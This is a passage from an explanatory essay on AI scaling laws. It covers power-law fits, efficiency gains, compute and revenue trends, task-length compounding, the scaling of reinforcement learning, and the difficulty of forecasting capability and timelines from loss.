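On this view, efficiency gains do not remove the problem, because they change only the constant in the power law. If a year of progress divides the compute needed by 3, accuracy on a fixed budget rises by only 5.6 percent. Ord also uses an estimate that training compute quadruples every year. Together, the two trends multiply effective compute by 12 each year and raise accuracy by about 13 percent. Doubling accuracy at that pace takes more than five years, by which time a training run uses about 2,300 times as much compute as at the start.

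However, Kaplan and colleagues' fit has no floor on the loss. The two Chinchilla fits do, and in them the compute required grows as the inverse of the excess loss (the loss above the floor) raised to the power 1/a_C, which is between 5.6 and 6.5. That is still steep, but it allows considerably faster progress. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the excess loss halves in less than two years.

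Ord's point about efficiency holds for most of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested. The main exception is the transformer. Steeper curves seem possible but rare, since there was only one such change in the years they studied. Researchers have not yet tested at large scale whether better data is another exception.

### Loss and usefulness

A common reply, which Ord partly accepts, is that people pay for what a model can do, not for a lower loss. A small drop in loss may include the change from writing a program that fails to writing one that runs.

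Comparing AI companies' spending with their revenue gives a rough test of returns. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to *Our latest work*, a list of recent findings from the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* reports that such companies' revenue has also been growing three- to fourfold a year. By contrast, a fourfold increase in training compute lowers the excess loss by only about 20 percent.

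Revenue has therefore roughly kept up with spending on compute, even though the loss falls slowly. This is fairly good evidence that poor scaling in loss need not mean poor financial returns. It is weaker evidence about what scaling itself contributes, because revenue also rises when more people use existing models, and much of the compute serves customers instead of training new models. Epoch AI expects revenue growth to slow as the companies get larger.

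### Small improvements in long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a more specific reason why loss could understate progress. Suppose a task has many steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of completing H steps is then p^H. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and taking logarithms gives

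H = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy on each step | Steps completed with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Between the second and third rows, the model's score on a test of single steps would rise by less than one percentage point, while the length of task it can complete grows tenfold.

Even with this compounding, task length still follows a power law in compute. When the per-step success rate p is close to 1, the task length H is about 0.69/(1 − p), so doubling H requires halving the error on each step. If that error falls as C^-a, task length grows as C^a, and doubling it takes 2^(1/a) times the compute. Measuring task length instead of error makes the improvement look larger, but the exponent has the same magnitude.

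The growth that Sinha and colleagues describe as exponential is growth over time. They cite METR, which found that the length of software tasks that frontier models complete half the time had been doubling every 7 months. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows about 4.9-fold in 7 months, enough to lower the excess loss by about a quarter at Chinchilla's refitted exponent. But doubling the task length through compounding alone would require the error rate on each step to halve. Compounding therefore cannot explain the trend by itself, and models must have become reliable at these tasks faster than their loss fell, or better at correcting their mistakes.

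The formula also assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a task and that models never correct themselves. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by giving each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then naming one word per turn and asking for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best one in this test, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50 percent chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

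Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but accuracy still fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. When Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the record of earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models trained to reason before answering did not have the problem. In a related test of how many steps a model could carry out within one turn, GPT-5 managed over 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Much of the improvement on long tasks thus seems to come from training models to reason and letting them use more compute when they answer.

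### Falling short of the predicted curve

In *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*, published on Econlib in November 2024, the economist Scott Sumner cited reports that new AI models were disappointing. The writer Gwern replied in the comments that returns had diminished from the start, and that developers had measured this and used it to plan their models. Gwern defined bad news as a model doing worse than the known power law predicted, and repeats that definition in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*.

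In a comment, Gwern distinguishes several ways a model can disappoint, which have quite different implications for further scaling. Training may have gone wrong, or the run may have used only 10 times the compute of the previous model instead of 100. The loss may have fallen as predicted while test scores stayed flat, or the scores may have risen without users noticing any benefit.

This is the right way to test whether a scaling law still holds, but it is hard for outsiders to apply because they need the company's forecast and its measured loss, not just an impression of the finished model. Even then, forecasts can be vague. Mlodozeniec and Frei found equally good fits whose compute estimates differed by a factor of 14 or more. Gwern also doesn't answer Ord's objection about resources, which applies even if a training run follows the predicted curve exactly.

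### Repeated efficiency doublings

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, considers how a steep power law can allow steady progress over time. Suppose a developer spends the same physical resources every year, and the amount of computation those resources provide doubles r times a year. After t years, the total compute relative to its starting level is

C(t)/C(0) = 1 + (2^(r·t) − 1)/(r·ln 2)

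and the excess loss is its original value times this ratio to the power −a_C. After a few years the term 2^(r·t) dominates, so the excess loss halves every

1/(a_C·r) years

Without efficiency gains, total compute grows linearly. At Chinchilla's refitted exponent of 0.178, the first halving then takes about 48 years and the second more than 2,000. The table shows how different rates of efficiency growth would change these times at the same exponent. Better algorithms and data count as extra compute in the table, as they do in estimates of effective compute.

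| Source of efficiency | Yearly gain | Time to halve the excess loss, eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 1.49 times | 9.8 years |
| Algorithms and data, Patel and Han | 1.57 times | 8.6 years |
| Algorithms and data, Ho and colleagues | 3 times | 3.5 years |
| Cheaper chips, with Ho and colleagues' rate | 4.5 times | 2.6 years |

Steady efficiency gains are the best answer to Ord's point that efficiency changes only the constant. If the constant falls by the same factor every year, the power law in compute implies that excess loss also falls by a fixed percentage every year. The exponent still matters, because it determines how many doublings of compute it takes to halve the excess loss.

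Lu concludes that continued progress requires repeated efficiency gains, but does not claim that those gains will arrive. If many improvements show their full benefit only at larger budgets, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a developer with constant resources might also see efficiency improve more slowly.

### Rising costs and faster progress

Developers have increased the compute used to train frontier language models about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Training costs have grown more slowly, about 3.5-fold a year, mostly because chips' performance per dollar has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023.

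If the Chinchilla fits still held, 10,000 times the compute would cut the excess loss to 19 to 24 percent of its original value, only a little over two halvings, before counting any gains in efficiency. Over the same years, AI went from writing passable paragraphs to doing substantial programming work.

AI capability has recently improved faster. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score rose by about 6 points a year for ordinary language models and has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. If training compute kept growing at its usual rate, each tenfold increase now comes with about 20 points of progress, up from about 9.

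High scores do not yet mean that a model can replace a worker. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. In image generation, by contrast, American adults recognised pictures from early versions of Midjourney as AI-generated about 71 percent of the time, but only 54 percent for models released since 2025, which is close to guessing.

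### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The faster progress since 2024 is weak evidence about pretraining alone, because developers now also use much more reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. They also let models use more compute on each answer. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on some benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in training efficiency. It also found that GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on training a smaller model further after pretraining.

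These methods may also require steep increases in compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's published charts that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning gives about the same improvement as 100 times more compute per answer. *How Well Does RL Scale?* extends the comparison to the improvements between GPT generations, each of which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. An improvement of that size would take about 1,000 times more compute per answer, or a million times more reinforcement learning. On this account, the early gains were affordable because developers had previously used so little reinforcement learning.

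The last estimate is rough. It combines a comparison between training and inference with the slopes of a few charts for two early reasoning models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that there is little data and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since those models. It adds that the price of reaching a given capability falls quickly, and that reinforcement learning can teach models tasks they could not do before with any amount of compute per answer.

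Both sides accept that the sources of progress have changed, so the rise from 6 to 14 points a year is not evidence that the pretraining exponent improved. A slowdown would also not show that the pretraining power law had failed.

### What forecasters can take from a scaling law

A scaling law is most useful for predicting the loss of a larger model trained with the same recipe on the same kind of text. Predicting capability also requires inferring task performance from loss, which is less reliable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 66 tasks. Performance improved steadily with scale on some, levelled off on others, and got worse on a few, even where the average loss fell smoothly.

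The usual way to forecast a model's accuracy is to fit an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy for each task. Its predictions were off by 3.56 percentage points on average, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have. They trained a small neural network to forecast accuracy from a model's past test scores and the probabilities it assigned to individual words. After seeing the first 20 percent of a training run, the network predicted accuracy over the rest with an average error of 1.99 points. It also picked the better of two training setups about 77 percent of the time.

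Test scores are hard to predict from loss partly because two models with the same average loss may have learned to predict different words, and so may be good at different things. The S-shaped curves also had about four times as much error on unfamiliar models as on new runs of the original ones. A forecaster should therefore trust a predicted loss more than a predicted test score, particularly for a new architecture or a task on which current models have barely improved.

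A date requires further assumptions, because a scaling law relates performance to compute and contains no calendar. Suppose a forecaster concludes that some result needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. The waiting time then depends on how fast spending and efficiency grow:

| Growth in training compute per year | Growth in efficiency per year | Years until 1,000 times the effective compute |
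|---|---|---|
| 5 times, the trend since 2020 | 10 times | 1.8 |
| 5 times | 3 times | 2.6 |
| 2.5 times, the growth in chip sales | 1.57 times | 5.1 |
| 1.49 times, constant spending on better chips | 1.57 times | 8.1 |

The current growth in training compute may not last. About a third of the growth since 2018 came from longer training runs. Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months by around 2027 and considers longer ones uneconomical. The leading companies have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more on total chip production within a few years, when annual investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion.

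Growth in algorithmic efficiency may itself depend on growth in compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of scale in past improvements as weak evidence against extrapolating past algorithmic progress. If new methods need larger training runs to show their benefit, a slowdown in spending would also slow efficiency growth, and AI would reach a given level of performance later than in a forecast that adjusts only for spending.
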